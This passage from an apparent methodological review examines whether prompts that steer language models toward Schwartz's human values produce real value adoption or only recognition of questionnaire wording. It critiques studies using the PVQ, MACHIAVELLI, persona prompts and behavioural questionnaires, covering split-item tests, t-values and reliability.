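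A test on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that score players' conduct, comes closer to measuring behaviour. The prompted power direction raised Qwen2.5 7B's power-seeking score by 11.3% relative to the unsteered model, and its score for ethical violations by 12.3%. The prompted benevolence direction lowered them by 3.1% and 7.5%. These changes are modest and come from one small model, but they match the intended values in a task very different from the PVQ. Since the researchers added directions rather than prompts, the result doesn't show that a prompt alone would have the same effect.

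### Recognition and role-play

One objection is that people also recognise values when they play a role. An actor playing a tycoon who craves power has to work out what the character wants, notice that a question about money or command is relevant to that, and answer accordingly. Most people wouldn't call this cheating. If a model does the same, evidence that it recognises power items can't show that it has failed to adopt the value.

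The reply is right that recognition and adoption aren't alternatives. But an actor in character would also respond when power is less obviously at stake, and wouldn't respond just because someone mentions power. Researchers could separate recognition from adoption by varying how easily a situation brings power to mind and whether power matters in it.

| | Power is at stake | Power is not at stake |
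|---|---|---|
| Power is easy to recognise | Choosing whether to accept a job running a department | Correcting the spelling in an essay about a dictator |
| Power is hard to recognise | Deciding who keeps the only editable copy of a shared schedule | Converting a recipe to metric units |

A model that has adopted the value should favour power in both situations in the left-hand column. A model that only reacts to signs of power would change its answer about the job but not the schedule, and might add admiring remarks to the essay. Researchers could ask other people whether power matters in each situation, instead of judging this themselves, and use Song and colleagues' yes-or-no test to measure how easily the model recognises it.

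People would also need to do the task themselves, with the same steering prompt. Someone asked to play a power-hungry character might overlook the shared schedule too. If the steering effect disappeared in the same situations for people and models, the situations themselves would probably be the cause. If it disappeared only for models, that would be much better evidence that their steering depended on obvious cues.

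## Testing on other items from the same questionnaire

Researchers can test for word matching using only the original questionnaire. The simplest method, as in the crossed design, is to write the steering prompt from some of a value's items and score the model on the rest. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the held-out items differ from those used in the prompt.

### Splitting a value's items

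The PVQ-RR's three items for conformity to rules describe someone for whom it is important "to follow rules even when no-one is watching", "never to violate rules or regulations" and "to obey all the laws". A researcher could hold out the item about laws and base a prompt on the other two: "You never break a rule or regulation, even when nobody would find out." The prompt and the held-out item share no content words, so exact word matching can't raise the score. But anyone who never breaks a regulation presumably obeys the law, so the model only has to understand the prompt to answer the held-out item as expected.

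Other values have more varied items. The PVQ-40's portraits for tradition, for example, include one about religion and one about modesty, and a prompt based on the first gives little indication of whether the person is modest.

A scale's reliability is a rough guide to how much its items repeat one another. If a scale has *k* items with similar spreads and a Cronbach's alpha of α, the average correlation between two of its items is:

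average correlation = α / (*k* − (*k* − 1)α)

The Israeli students' alphas of 0.79 for the three hedonism items and 0.37 for the four tradition items therefore imply average correlations between items of about 0.56 and 0.13. A model steered towards hedonism will easily pass a split-item test. A model steered with a prompt about religion might fail on the modesty item, as a religious person might.

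### Shorter and longer versions

Choosing a prompt with the PVQ-21 and testing it on the PVQ-40 may not get around this, because the two versions are closely related. GESIS, a German social science institute, gives the scoring key for the PVQ-21, also called the Human Values Scale. Carepatron's *Portrait Values Questionnaire* includes the key for the PVQ-40. Items 1 to 20 count towards the same values in both, but item 21 counts towards hedonism in the PVQ-21 and security in the PVQ-40.

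The same item number can refer to different text in the PVQ-21 and the PVQ-40. Item 9 counts towards tradition in both, but in the PVQ-21 it describes a humble and modest person, a portrait that is item 38 in the PVQ-40. Researchers who want to exclude shared items therefore have to compare the wording.

Removing the shared portraits leaves about half of the PVQ-40, with only a few items for each of the ten values. For power, the only item numbered above 21 is 39, about a man who "always wants to be the one who makes the decisions", which is very close to the older portrait of someone who likes to be in charge. The overlap also means that Song and colleagues' similar recognition scores for the two versions are close to one result measured twice.

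Item wording also depends on the edition. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* describes a new edition for the European Social Survey in which each item is a single statement about "this person" instead of two sentences about a man or a woman. A prompt could overlap with a sentence that appears only in the old edition.

### Splitting a much larger set of statements

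Researchers can hold out far more material when they have hundreds of statements for each trait. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) used an Anthropic dataset of short statements written by a language model. It has 1,000 statements for each of 133 traits and opinions, half in favour and half against. The researchers kept 32 of these, including agreeableness, risk-seeking and political liberalism. For each one, they set aside 100 statements for steering and 200 for scoring in each direction.

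The steering prompt begins "You abide by the following principles" and lists one or more statements from the steering set. The model then answers whether it would say a statement from the scoring set. Some scoring statements express the value and others oppose it, so a model can't raise its score by always answering yes.

The steering and scoring sets share no statements, but their statements still have a lot in common. In Miehling and colleagues' illustration for conscientiousness, one steering statement is about doing "a thorough job", and the scoring statement contrasts a haphazard approach with "being thorough and careful". Their examples for agreeableness include statements that it is important to be kind and that it is important to treat people "with kindness and respect", and a split can easily put one in the prompt and the other in the test.

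The selection of statements probably makes this worse. Each statement has a confidence score, which estimates how likely its label is to be right, and the researchers dropped statements that scored below 0.85. This removes badly labelled statements, but it also favours ones whose trait is obvious. A model can then easily recognise the trait in both the prompt and the test.

The results fit that explanation. The more capable models reached their maximum steering effect after fewer statements. Miehling and colleagues attribute this to the models inferring what the user wants and treating further statements as redundant. Construct recognition starts with inferring the trait, but a model that consistently adopted the trait would also need to infer it.

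They measure success with a steerability index. For steering in the positive direction, it is:

index = (distance from unsteered model to the positive extreme − distance from steered model to the positive extreme) / (distance between the two extremes)

Dividing by the full distance between the extremes does not remove the ceiling effect. Llama 3 8B's baseline probability of giving the positive answer was 0.98 for agreeableness, so steering could hardly raise it. Across all 32 dimensions the average baseline was about 0.75, leaving roughly three times as much room to go down as up. With one steering statement, the model's index averaged 0.22 in the positive direction and −0.56 in the negative one across four groups of dimensions. Miehling and colleagues conclude that models are easier to steer negatively, but much of this difference may come from the model's high baseline.

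Each statement in their dataset is labeled for only one dimension, so the dataset can't show whether a prompt about one trait affects another. Schwartz's questionnaires are more useful for this because his theory predicts which other values should change.

### Values the prompt does not name

Word matching should mostly affect items that resemble the prompt, while recognition and consistent adoption should also raise neighbouring values and lower opposed ones.

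Rozen and colleagues tested this by comparing their Value Anchor prompts with those using names, demographic details or generated personas. They gave each of six models the PVQ-RR 300 times per type of prompt and calculated how strongly the 19 values correlated with one another across the runs.

They then turned the correlations into a map, placing values that rise and fall together close to one another and opposed values far apart. In data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, the values form a circle. The researchers rotated and shifted each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, then measured how far apart the corresponding points were. A distance of 0 means the maps are identical. The table gives the results at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness.

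| Model | Value Anchor | Demographic details | Generated persona | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.16 | no usable answers | 0.31 | 0.23 |

At temperature 0.7, the Value Anchor also did best or tied for best in every model except Gemma 2 27B, where demographic details did slightly better (0.15 against 0.17). Its lead over the next best prompt was large for Gemini Pro and Llama and small for GPT-4.

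Rozen and colleagues explain the match by how scores vary around the circle when a prompt anchors one value. The anchored value scores highest, its neighbours score almost as high, and the scores fall to a minimum on the opposite side. A sine curve fits this pattern well in all the models except Gemma 2 9B.

This curve is enough to produce the human-like map. Suppose researchers use each of the 19 anchors equally often, and each value's score depends only on the cosine of its angle from the anchor. The correlation between any two values across the runs is then the cosine of the angle between them, which makes the map a perfect circle. Neighbouring values are about 19° apart, so they correlate at 0.95, and values on opposite sides correlate at nearly −1.

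If the anchors worked only through shared words, each would raise only its own value, and every pair of values would correlate at −1/18, or about −0.06. All the values would be equally far apart, so they would not form a circle. The circle in Rozen and colleagues' results therefore rules out this explanation.

But the match is weaker evidence of how well models simulate a population. Most people aren't devoted to a single value, and neighbouring values correlate far below 0.95 in people. The anchors also make the runs differ on exactly the dimensions the questionnaire measures, whereas a surname gives the model little reason to change its values. With names, GPT-4 gave many of the values almost identical average scores.

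The pattern doesn't require the model to have adopted a value either. A program that scored each item by how close its meaning is to the anchor's might produce much the same curve.

A stricter test is whether an opposed value's raw score, before any centring, falls below its score in the unsteered model. The opposed value also needs room to fall. GPT-4o mini, the model in Hyland and colleagues' study, already rates power near the bottom of the scale and concern for others at the very top. Checking whether a power prompt lowers universalism is therefore a better test than checking whether a universalism prompt lowers power.

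### Prompts for and against a value

Hyland and colleagues steered GPT-4o mini towards and away from each of Schwartz's ten values, using the trait-word prompts described earlier. This gave 20 personas, which they ran 300 times each alongside a neutral persona. Every prompt in favour of a value raised that value's score above the neutral persona's, and every prompt against a value lowered it.

Other values changed too. The researchers plotted all the runs on one chart using linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the combinations of scores that best separate labelled groups. Personas that didn't value self-direction or stimulation were near those that valued conformity, tradition and security. The persona that didn't value power was near those that valued benevolence and universalism.

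The case of power is good evidence against word matching. The prompt describes the persona as "characterised by weakness, knowledge, fairy", and none of these words has much to do with caring for other people, so the model must have drawn on a link between not valuing power and caring about others. The chart is weaker evidence of how distinct the personas are, because the method is designed to make groups look separate.

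The persona prompted against achievement shows why the other values matter. Its prompt uses the words "state, incapable, stupid", and the model gave nearly every item on the questionnaire one of the lowest answers. Hyland and colleagues call this persona unsuccessful, and its runs were scattered across the chart. It still passed the test for its target value, because the low answers included those on the achievement items.

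The exceptions for security appeared when Hyland and colleagues centred the scores and compared each persona with the median of the 49 cultural groups. The persona that valued security scored below that median on societal security, which concerns the safety of the country, and the persona that did not value security scored above it on personal security. The researchers suggest that the prompts may not have worked fully, or that people care more about security than the model does.

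The model's starting point could explain the result for societal security. Without steering, the model rated societal security about a point lower than personal security, so a sizeable increase could still leave it below the human median. Centring may explain the other exception. If the prompt against security also lowered most other answers, subtracting the persona's low average would raise its centred security score.

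### What a large t-value means

Hyland and colleagues report these results as t-values, which divide the difference between two averages by the uncertainty in that difference. The t-value was 155 for the tradition prompt and 20 for the tolerance prompt, the smallest for any prompt in favour of a value. Because a t-value depends on the uncertainty as well as the size of the difference, these figures don't show that tradition was almost eight times as easy to steer.

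If both conditions have *n* runs and the same standard deviation *s*, then:

*t* = difference / (*s* × √(2/*n*))

The number of runs and the model's randomness therefore affect the result as much as the size of the shift does. Hyland and colleagues measured the average standard deviation of the scores at several temperatures, so a reader can calculate t for the same shift under different settings.

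| Shift in score | Temperature | Standard deviation | Runs per condition | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.5 | 0.63 | 300 | 39 |
| 2 points | 1 | 0.53 | 300 | 46 |
| 2 points | 0.5 | 0.41 | 300 | 60 |
| 2 points | 1 | 0.53 | 1,200 | 92 |

Lowering the temperature or quadrupling the runs increases t without changing the effect of the prompt. At temperature 0, where the answers barely vary, t can become arbitrarily large.

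With 300 runs per condition and a standard deviation of 0.53, a shift of only 0.14 points passes Hyland and colleagues' threshold for significance. Even using masculine instead of gender-neutral pronouns in the items significantly lowered the score for power over people (t = −11.5).

Tolerance probably had a low t-value because its score had little room to rise. The unsteered model already averaged 4.95 on it, compared with 1.75 on Tradition, and the answers appear to have been recoded to a scale of 0 to 5.

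Repeated runs give a precise estimate of what one model does with one wording, but they also don't tell us whether another prompt or another set of items would give the same result. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 145,560 ratings for *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, a study of how well personas can ignore what the model knows. They calculated the uncertainty by resampling the items, of which the main comparison had 88, because repeated answers to one item agree much more closely than answers to different items.

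A steering study based on the PVQ-RR has only three items per value, and more runs can't make up for that. It would be more useful to report the shift in points for each item and the spread across several differently worded prompts.

### Asking the items one at a time

Before testing the personas, Hyland and colleagues compared five ways of presenting the PVQ-RR to the unsteered model. They counted how many of the 19 scales reached a Cronbach's alpha of 0.60, their threshold for acceptable reliability. The last column gives the average score for societal security.

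| Presentation | Reliable scales | Societal security |
|---|---|---|
| Each item in a separate conversation | 0 of 19 | 1.71 |
| All items in one prompt | 16 of 19 | 2.79 |
| All items in one prompt, random order | 13 of 19 | 3.07 |
| One item at a time in the same conversation | 15 of 19 | 4.28 |
| One item at a time in the same conversation, random order | 15 of 19 | 3.37 |

Hyland and colleagues conclude that the model needs the surrounding items to reason coherently about values. But the zero in the first row doesn't show that its answers were incoherent. For a scale with *k* items, alpha is:

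α = (*k* / (*k* − 1)) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of their total)

When people answer, some care about a value more than others, so their totals vary a lot and alpha rises. There are no such differences when a model gets the same prompt 300 times. If it answers each item in a separate conversation, the random variation in one answer is unrelated to the variation in the others. The variance of the total then equals the sum of the items' variances, and alpha is about 0, even if the model's average answers are perfectly consistent. The 19 values of alpha lie between −0.14 and 0.13.

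Showing all the items together lets earlier answers influence later ones. If the model happens to rate one item about wealth highly, that rating is in its context when it answers the next. A high alpha then shows that the answers agree within one conversation, but the model might answer differently in another.

The researchers also suggest that random order lowers reliability because it separates related items, but the standard order already separates them. For example, the three items for power over people are numbers 6, 29 and 41, according to Rozen and colleagues. A more likely reason is that a new order in each run adds random variation.

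The differences in averages matter more for steering. The average score for societal security varied by more than 2.5 points depending on how the items were presented, as much as a strong steering effect. Researchers therefore need to present the items the same way with and without the steering prompt.

In a split-item test, the model can match its earlier answers if the held-out items appear next to the ones used to write the prompt, so each held-out item should have its own conversation. Researchers could then measure reliability across many different personas rather than across repetitions of one. If personas that score high on one power item also score high on another, the consistency must come from the persona descriptions.

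Rozen and colleagues' map of values doesn't seem to depend on showing all the questions at once. When they asked the two Llama models the questions one after another, the distance for the Value Anchor stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. This test is weaker than one that uses separate conversations, because a model that sees its earlier answers can still make later ones consistent with them.

### Newly written questions

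Writing new questions gets around the small number of items in existing scales. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 attributes, from age to risk tolerance. It measured how much changing one attribute altered a model's preference between two answers, using 226 questions about opinions, decisions and social judgments. The study fitted its predictions on 181 of the questions and tested them on the other 45, which were newly written.

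The study's main question was how training changes the effect of a persona. It compared seven small models before and after instruction tuning or a similar stage. Multiplying every persona effect in the untuned model by the same number predicted the effects in the tuned model with 64% to 79% less squared error than predicting no effect. This held for questions not used to choose the number. Persona effects can therefore follow a pattern that extends to new questions, although the prediction relied on knowing how the untuned model answered each one.

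The more detailed patterns were less stable when the prompt's wording changed. Zhou and colleagues estimated how much training strengthened or weakened the effect of each attribute, then applied these estimates to a reworded prompt. In all six pairs of models they tested, new estimates from the reworded prompt predicted the answers better than the original estimates did. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, but after the researchers removed the average that all the estimates shared, the correlation fell to between 0.15 and 0.63.

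A prompt that works on new items may still owe its success to lucky wording, so a study of value steering should hold out prompts as well as items. For example, researchers could write ten descriptions of a value, use five to choose between methods, and report results for the other five.

### Turning items into situations

Researchers can also replace a statement about a person with a situation that calls for a decision. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) had GPT-5.2 rewrite personality items this way in *PersonaManifold*. They told it to write a concrete scenario that ends by asking what the respondent would do, without naming the trait or making one answer obviously correct. In one rewritten item, the respondent is in a hotel hallway with an envelope containing $500 and no cameras in sight.

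They also had GPT-5.2 write new questions for six psychological frameworks, including moral foundations and Schwartz's values. One question for Schwartz's values describes a job offer in a country with better career prospects but fewer personal freedoms. The respondent's family would prefer to stay, and the four options are to accept, decline, negotiate remote work or go for a year.

This removes the "like me" scale and most of the wording that a prompt could match. But the questions for Schwartz's values aren't fully independent of a steering prompt that quotes his definitions, because GPT-5.2 wrote them from those same definitions. *PERSONA* (2026) also turns personality items into scenarios. It gives the writing model the name of the trait and whether the item represents a high or low level of it, and the model has to write a situation in which the response would reveal that level. The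 tested model may easily recognise a scenario written for this purpose too.

The answers are harder to score than questionnaire responses. Xu and colleagues used them to measure how similarly two personas behaved, rather than how strongly each persona held a value. They asked psychology students to read three personas' answers and decide which of two personas was more like the third. The students agreed with the automatic measure 91% of the time on questions about risk-taking, but only 82% of the time on Schwartz's values, the lowest of the six frameworks.

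The same action can express different values. Someone who declines a job abroad could be putting family first or could want to keep their personal freedoms. To use a question about such a choice in a steering test, researchers would need to know which answers people with a given value choose, and the questionnaire's scoring key doesn't include that information.

How researchers select questions can also exaggerate steering effects. Xu and colleagues tested 180 questions on 500 personas and removed 30, mostly because the personas gave similar answers. This makes sense for comparing personas, since a question they all answer alike doesn't distinguish them. But if researchers use the remaining questions to measure how much prompts change behaviour, they have discarded many of the cases where prompts made little difference. They could avoid this by selecting questions with one set of personas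 and reporting all results, including failures, for a different set of questions.

### Invented items

A newly written question can still refer to things the model knows about. In their study of what personas can ignore, Lee and colleagues dealt with this by inventing the subject of the question. They paired little-known real products and organisations with made-up names of similar form, such as "Psyllium husk" and "Psyllyer humb". They generated 1,158 candidate names and discarded 697 that at least one of the tested models claimed to recognise.

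They then told each persona that it had never heard of the item. When two models had to say whether they knew the item, neither claimed to know a real one in 96 attempts. But when personas in five models rated the items on a seven-point scale, they still rated real items with a good reputation 0.32 points higher than the invented equivalents. They rated the real item higher in 72 of the 88 pairs.

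Items with a bad reputation showed no apparent effect on average because two opposite effects offset each other. Personas rated real items 0.36 points lower than invented ones when the question was directly about the documented fact, such as whether a household chemical was safe, but 0.44 points higher when the question was less direct, such as whether they would buy from a company. Lee and colleagues noticed this difference only after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

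The differences are small. A persona with expert knowledge gave good and bad items ratings at least 2.8 points apart. Some of the gap may also come from the names, because the real and invented ones weren't perfectly matched. Without ratings from people who had never heard of the products, we can't tell from the study how far the personas were from real respondents.

Even so, the results suggest that telling a model to disregard what it knows about the PVQ would not be a reliable control. Asking whether it recognised the questionnaire wouldn't be reliable either, because what the personas said they knew didn't match how they rated the items.

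Invented subjects could be particularly useful for political prompts. A model's training data may include many arguments about selling drinking water as a commodity, along with which side usually takes which position. It can't include arguments about whether fishing permits for the imaginary Lake Orrin should go to the highest bidder, so to answer as a left-libertarian, the model would have to infer what left-libertarianism implies about the permits.

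Inventing a lake keeps the model from relying on its memory of a particular debate, but the model could still recognise the proposal as a question about markets and give the answer it associates with the left. Making the political category less obvious is harder. The question could describe a lake where two families have fished for generations, a newcomer wants a share, and the stock can support only one more boat. A model might then favour any of several solutions, and researchers would again need to know how real left-libertarians would choose.

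## Testing on other questionnaires and other tasks

In tests with held-out items or invented subjects, the model still answers the same kind of question. A harder test is to write the prompt with one questionnaire in mind and then measure its effect with another, or with a task that isn't a questionnaire. Researchers have tried this with donation surveys, political opinions, replies to real users and short stories. The steering effect tends to become weaker or harder to interpret as the task becomes less closely related to the prompt.

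### Questionnaires about behaviour

Yehudai and colleagues gave seven models prompts based on Schwartz's definitions and measured the results with the PVQ-40 and five other questionnaires. The table shows what each of the five covers and how closely the models' answers matched patterns in people, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match.

| Questionnaire | What respondents do | Average similarity to people |
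|---|---|---|
| Paired Charity Game | Choose between keeping 15 shekels and giving them away | 77.7 |
| Everyday Behavior Questionnaire | Say how often they did 85 things in the past year | 72.5 |
| Big Five Inventory-2 (BFI-2) | Rate 60 descriptions of personality | 64.4 |
| Donation Causes | Rate how likely they are to give to each of nine causes | 45.2 |
| Prosocialness Scale | Say how often they help, share and comfort, in 16 items | 39.1 |

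In the charity game, a player who gives up the money passes 15 shekels to an anonymous partner, and the researchers donate another 15 to a cause of the player's choice.

A model prompted to care about one value doesn't resemble a population, so the researchers mixed the answers from different prompts. One study suggests that up to 53% of people have no single dominant value. The mix that best matched the structure of human values used answers from the unprompted model for that group and answers from value prompts for everyone else, in proportion to how common each dominant value is.

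The researchers calculated two similarity scores. For value similarity, they mapped the ten values from the PVQ answers, much as Rozen and colleagues did, fitted the map to the human one, and subtracted the remaining mismatch from 1. The best mix averaged 82.8 out of 100. This score depends entirely on the PVQ, so it doesn't show whether steering has effects beyond that questionnaire.

Behaviour similarity is more useful here. The researchers correlated each value with each behaviour across the simulated respondents, which gives 50 correlations for ten values and five personality traits. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between these and the corresponding correlations from published studies of people.

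This score ignores the size of the effects. Suppose in people, donating to environmental groups correlates at 0.3 with universalism, 0.1 with achievement and −0.2 with power. A model with correlations of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.6 would get a perfect score, although its donations depend far more on its values than a person's do. A high score shows that the prompts favour roughly the right behaviours, but the effects could be much too strong or too weak.

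The researchers measured values and behaviour separately, so a model couldn't make its behaviour answers consistent with its PVQ answers. The link between the two sets of answers has to come from the prompt.

The human data are weakest for the charity game, which has the highest score in the table. They come from only 46 business students, so each correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.3. The game also produces very few correlations because it measures a single decision.

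### Which of the five share wording with the prompts

The Everyday Behavior Questionnaire is closely related to the PVQ in design, though it uses a different answer scale. Its 85 items fall into 19 groups, one for each value in Schwartz's refined theory. Turning "It is important to her to obey all the laws" into a question about how often someone broke the law last year would produce a similar item. Every value prompt therefore has at least one group of items that researchers wrote to match its value.

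The Prosocialness Scale covers sharing, helping, caring for others and empathising with them. The benevolence prompt describes someone who values "being helpful" and the welfare of people close to them, so it reveals most of the answers. The universalism prompt, which mentions the welfare of all people, reveals nearly as many. The prompts for hedonism and stimulation don't mention helping.

The personality questionnaire also partly overlaps with the prompts. The benevolence prompt contains "helpful" and "forgiving", and the BFI-44, the predecessor of the BFI-2, includes "is helpful and unselfish with others" and "has a forgiving nature". The self-direction prompt mentions curiosity, and the BFI-44 includes "is curious about many different things".

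Only some of the nine donation causes overlap with a prompt. The universalism prompt ends with "environmental protection", and one of the causes is environmental organisations. The tradition prompt mentions religion, and another cause is religious organisations. No prompt mentions sports clubs or the arts, which are also among the causes.

The charity game is the best candidate for a held-out questionnaire whose wording doesn't overlap with the prompts, since none of them mentions dividing money with a stranger. But the game is easy to recognise as a choice between selfishness and generosity, which is also the contrast between power and benevolence on Schwartz's circle.

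The Prosocialness Scale scored about half as high as the charity game, though it should have scored higher if shared wording produced the similarity scores. The scores don't seem to follow the overlap in wording, but a comparison of only five questionnaires with such different human samples isn't conclusive.

A more serious limit is that all five rely on the model's self-reports. A model can answer that it "always" helps others without having helped anyone, and its charity game involves no real money. The five are therefore good tests of whether a prompt works on other questionnaires, but weak tests of behaviour.

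Yehudai and colleagues also asked the models whether they agreed with statements about politics, ethics, religion and personality. Prompts for conservation and self-enhancement values produced more agreement with conservative political views than prompts for the opposite values, as expected from research on people. But some of the prompts already had political content. The universalism prompt mentions "social justice, equality, and environmental protection", and the security prompt mentions "national security" and "social order".

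### Definitions compared with a completed questionnaire

Yehudai and colleagues also compared their value prompts with the completed PVQ described earlier, used alone or together with the value prompt. The table gives behaviour similarity, averaged over the five questionnaires.

| Model | Value prompt | Completed PVQ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 65.6 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64.5 | 60.9 | 66.7 |
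| Llama 3 70B | 62.9 | 61.2 | 65.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 51.1 | 47.5 | 54.4 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 61.8 | 18.2 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.9 | 18.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 56.4 | 16.8 | 41.2 |
| Average | 59.0 | 41.5 | 55.6 |

On average, definitions work much better than a completed questionnaire, but almost all of the difference comes from three models. The four models at the top of the table average 61.0 with a value prompt and 59.3 with a completed PVQ, while the other three average 56.4 and 17.8.

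Yehudai and colleagues conclude that stronger models make better use of implicit information about values. The results for GPT-OSS and Llama 3 fit this, but Qwen3 235B, the model with the most parameters, got the lowest score of all from the completed PVQ. Its score with the value prompt also differed much more between this experiment (56.4) and the main one (68.0) than any other model's did, so something besides capability may have affected its answers.

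In the four models where prompting with a completed PVQ worked, its 40 ratings gave almost as much usable information as a definition of the value. These models didn't need the value named or explained. The completed PVQ still overlaps with the Prosocialness Scale and the BFI-2, because its items about caring for others and forgiving them are close in meaning to parts of both.

### Training on the questionnaire's format

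An early attempt to give models human values shows how misleading a good PVQ score can be. In *From Values to Opinions*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's LLaMA 7B to match target value profiles. Because they trained the model rather than prompting it, we can infer little about prompts from the size of the effects, but the training material had a lot in common with the PVQ test.

The researchers used the PVQ answers of 54,763 Europeans to sort them into 100 groups of people with similar values. The averages for these groups and for 28 countries gave them 128 target profiles, and they trained a separate version of the model for each one. The training data consisted of arguments on topics such as school uniforms, labeled with the values they expressed.

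The training had two parts. In one, the model learned which arguments a person with the target profile would or wouldn't make. In the other, it rated arguments from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The correct answer named the value in the argument, stated how important that value was to the target group, and gave the matching number. The PVQ test used the same instructions and only replaced the argument with a questionnaire item. The model had therefore practised recognising a value and converting its importance into a score.

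Kang and colleagues measured the remaining error by putting the model's scores and the target scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaging the squared differences. The prompt in the table gave the untrained model the target scores and a definition of each value.

| Test | Prompt only | Trained on arguments | Trained on PVQ-style ratings | Trained on both | Reduction in error, prompt to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
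| PVQ | 0.189 | 0.182 | 0.053 | 0.034 | 82% |
| Everyday behaviour | 0.073 | 0.137 | 0.075 | 0.071 | 3% |
| Survey opinions | 0.137 | 0.174 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 28% |

Training cut the error by 82% on the PVQ, the test it most resembled, and by only 3% on behaviour. In square-root terms, a typical PVQ error fell from about 43% of the scale to 18%, while a typical error on behaviour stayed at about 27%.

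Training on arguments alone did worse than the full method on all three tests, and worse than the prompt on two of them, so practice with the PVQ's format clearly helped. But that practice doesn't explain all of the improvement. Adding arguments to the PVQ-style ratings improved the PVQ score further, and the ratings alone reduced the error on survey opinions, where the questions used other formats, such as yes or no and scales from 0 to 10. Some of that gain might come from practice at giving a clear numerical answer, which an early model without instruction tuning would have needed.

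The behaviour test is weak evidence in either direction. Kang and colleagues asked the model whether it would act as people did in 500 everyday scenarios from the ValueNet dataset. They had no record of what people with each value profile do, so they compared the model's rate of agreement with the target value score. Someone in the middle of the scale for achievement, for example, should agree with about half of the achievement scenarios. This assumes that values translate directly into behaviour, which is part of what the test is supposed to find out.

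The ValueNet scenarios may not match their labels either. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked people how similar a sample of ValueNet texts was to their own thoughts, and compared the ratings with each person's PVQ scores. Only 5% of the labels agreed with the results. One ValueNet scenario that counts against achievement is "I am the original loser." Most people might disagree with that sentence, whether or not they care about achievement.

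The opinion test is better because it compares the model with the real survey answers of people in the target group. The error on this test fell by 28% overall, but it nearly doubled, from 0.072 to 0.140, on the 45 questions about how democracy should work. Prompting the 2023 version of ChatGPT gave a larger error (0.169) than training models on ratings or on both parts, but ChatGPT refused to answer about 30% of the political questions, and the researchers left refusals out of its score.

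### Personas and realistic replies

Demographic prompts allow a cleaner comparison because they contain none of the PVQ's wording. Song and colleagues gave seven models eight short personas, such as "You are 80 years old or older. Please think, behave, and talk accordingly." They measured how each persona changed the models' PVQ-40 scores and the probabilities the models assigned to the replies in Value Portrait.

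For each persona, the researchers centred the prompted and unprompted scores for the ten values, then subtracted the unprompted scores from the prompted ones. They calculated similar differences for 37,398 people in the European Social Survey, comparing the average for a group, such as people over 80, with the average for everyone. The cosine between the two sets of differences is 1 if the persona shifts the values in exactly the human direction and −1 if it shifts them in the opposite direction.

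| Persona | PVQ-40 | Realistic replies |
|---|---|---|
| Male | +0.68 | −0.59 |
| Female | +0.06 | +0.62 |
| Aged 20 to 39 | +0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or older | +0.89 | +0.05 |
| Right-wing | +0.70 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | +0.86 | +0.65 |
| Education below university | +0.53 | −0.40 |
| University education | +0.10 | +0.35 |
| Average | +0.60 | −0.03 |

The PVQ-40 scores moved in a human-like direction for all eight personas, although the match was very weak for women and university graduates. The realistic replies showed no such pattern. On the PVQ-40, 62 of the 80 changes in individual values had the same sign as in people, compared with 40 on the replies, the number expected by chance.

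Recognizing which value an item tests can explain part of this gap. The PVQ item makes the value obvious, so a model that associates old age with tradition can supply the answer. That stereotype is harder to apply in a reply about whether to invite a girlfriend to the cinema, which doesn't make any value obvious. Matching words can't explain the gap, because a description of someone as over 80 shares no wording with a portrait of someone who values tradition.

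The size of the PVQ changes supports this explanation. Right-wing Europeans scored 0.12 points below the overall average on universalism and 0.06 points above it on power. The right-wing persona lowered the models' universalism by 2.47 points and raised their power by 2.13. The human differences look smaller because the overall average includes the right-wing respondents, but by far less than a factor of 20. The models seem to have exaggerated an idea of how right-wing people differ from others.

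The questions also differ in how relevant they make the persona. A PVQ item asks how much a described person is "like you", which directs the model to the persona. When the model answers a question from an advice column, the persona's age or education may not matter. For example, people of different ages might give much the same advice about the cinema.

### What the probabilities can show

The average of −0.03 is less informative than it looks. Song and colleagues describe the results as incoherent because opposite personas had opposite signs, such as −0.69 for right-wing and +0.65 for left-wing. But the changes in the models' probabilities were almost the same for both. The cosine between the changes for the right-wing and left-wing personas is about 0.93, calculated from the rounded figures they publish for each value. For the other three pairs it is between 0.86 and 0.92.

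Men and women make up the whole sample, so if men score above average on a value, women must score below it. The human changes for men and women therefore point in opposite directions. If a model's probabilities change in the same way for both personas, that change will match one group about as much as it contradicts the other, so the average of the two cosines will be close to zero whatever the change was.

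The results suggest that all eight personas had much the same effect on the replies. Each raised the relative probability of replies linked to benevolence, universalism and self-direction, and lowered it for replies linked to achievement. Style may be the cause, because GPT-4o wrote all the replies in Value Portrait, and the instruction to "talk accordingly" could make a polished, assistant-like reply less likely whatever the reply recommends.

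A better comparison would subtract the effect of the left-wing persona from that of the right-wing one, which would remove any effect they share. Song and colleagues' table of changes by value can't be used for this, because they rescaled each persona's changes in probability to the same overall length. A neutral persona with the same instruction to think and talk accordingly would also help.

The measure also depends on reply length. A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words and word fragments, so longer replies usually have lower probabilities. When Song and colleagues corrected for length, the average rank correlation between the unprompted models' reply profiles and their PVQ-40 scores fell from 0.31 to −0.04. They argue, correctly, that both versions show a gap between questionnaires and replies, but a result that changes this much with the correction is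 a poor basis for estimating the size of the gap.

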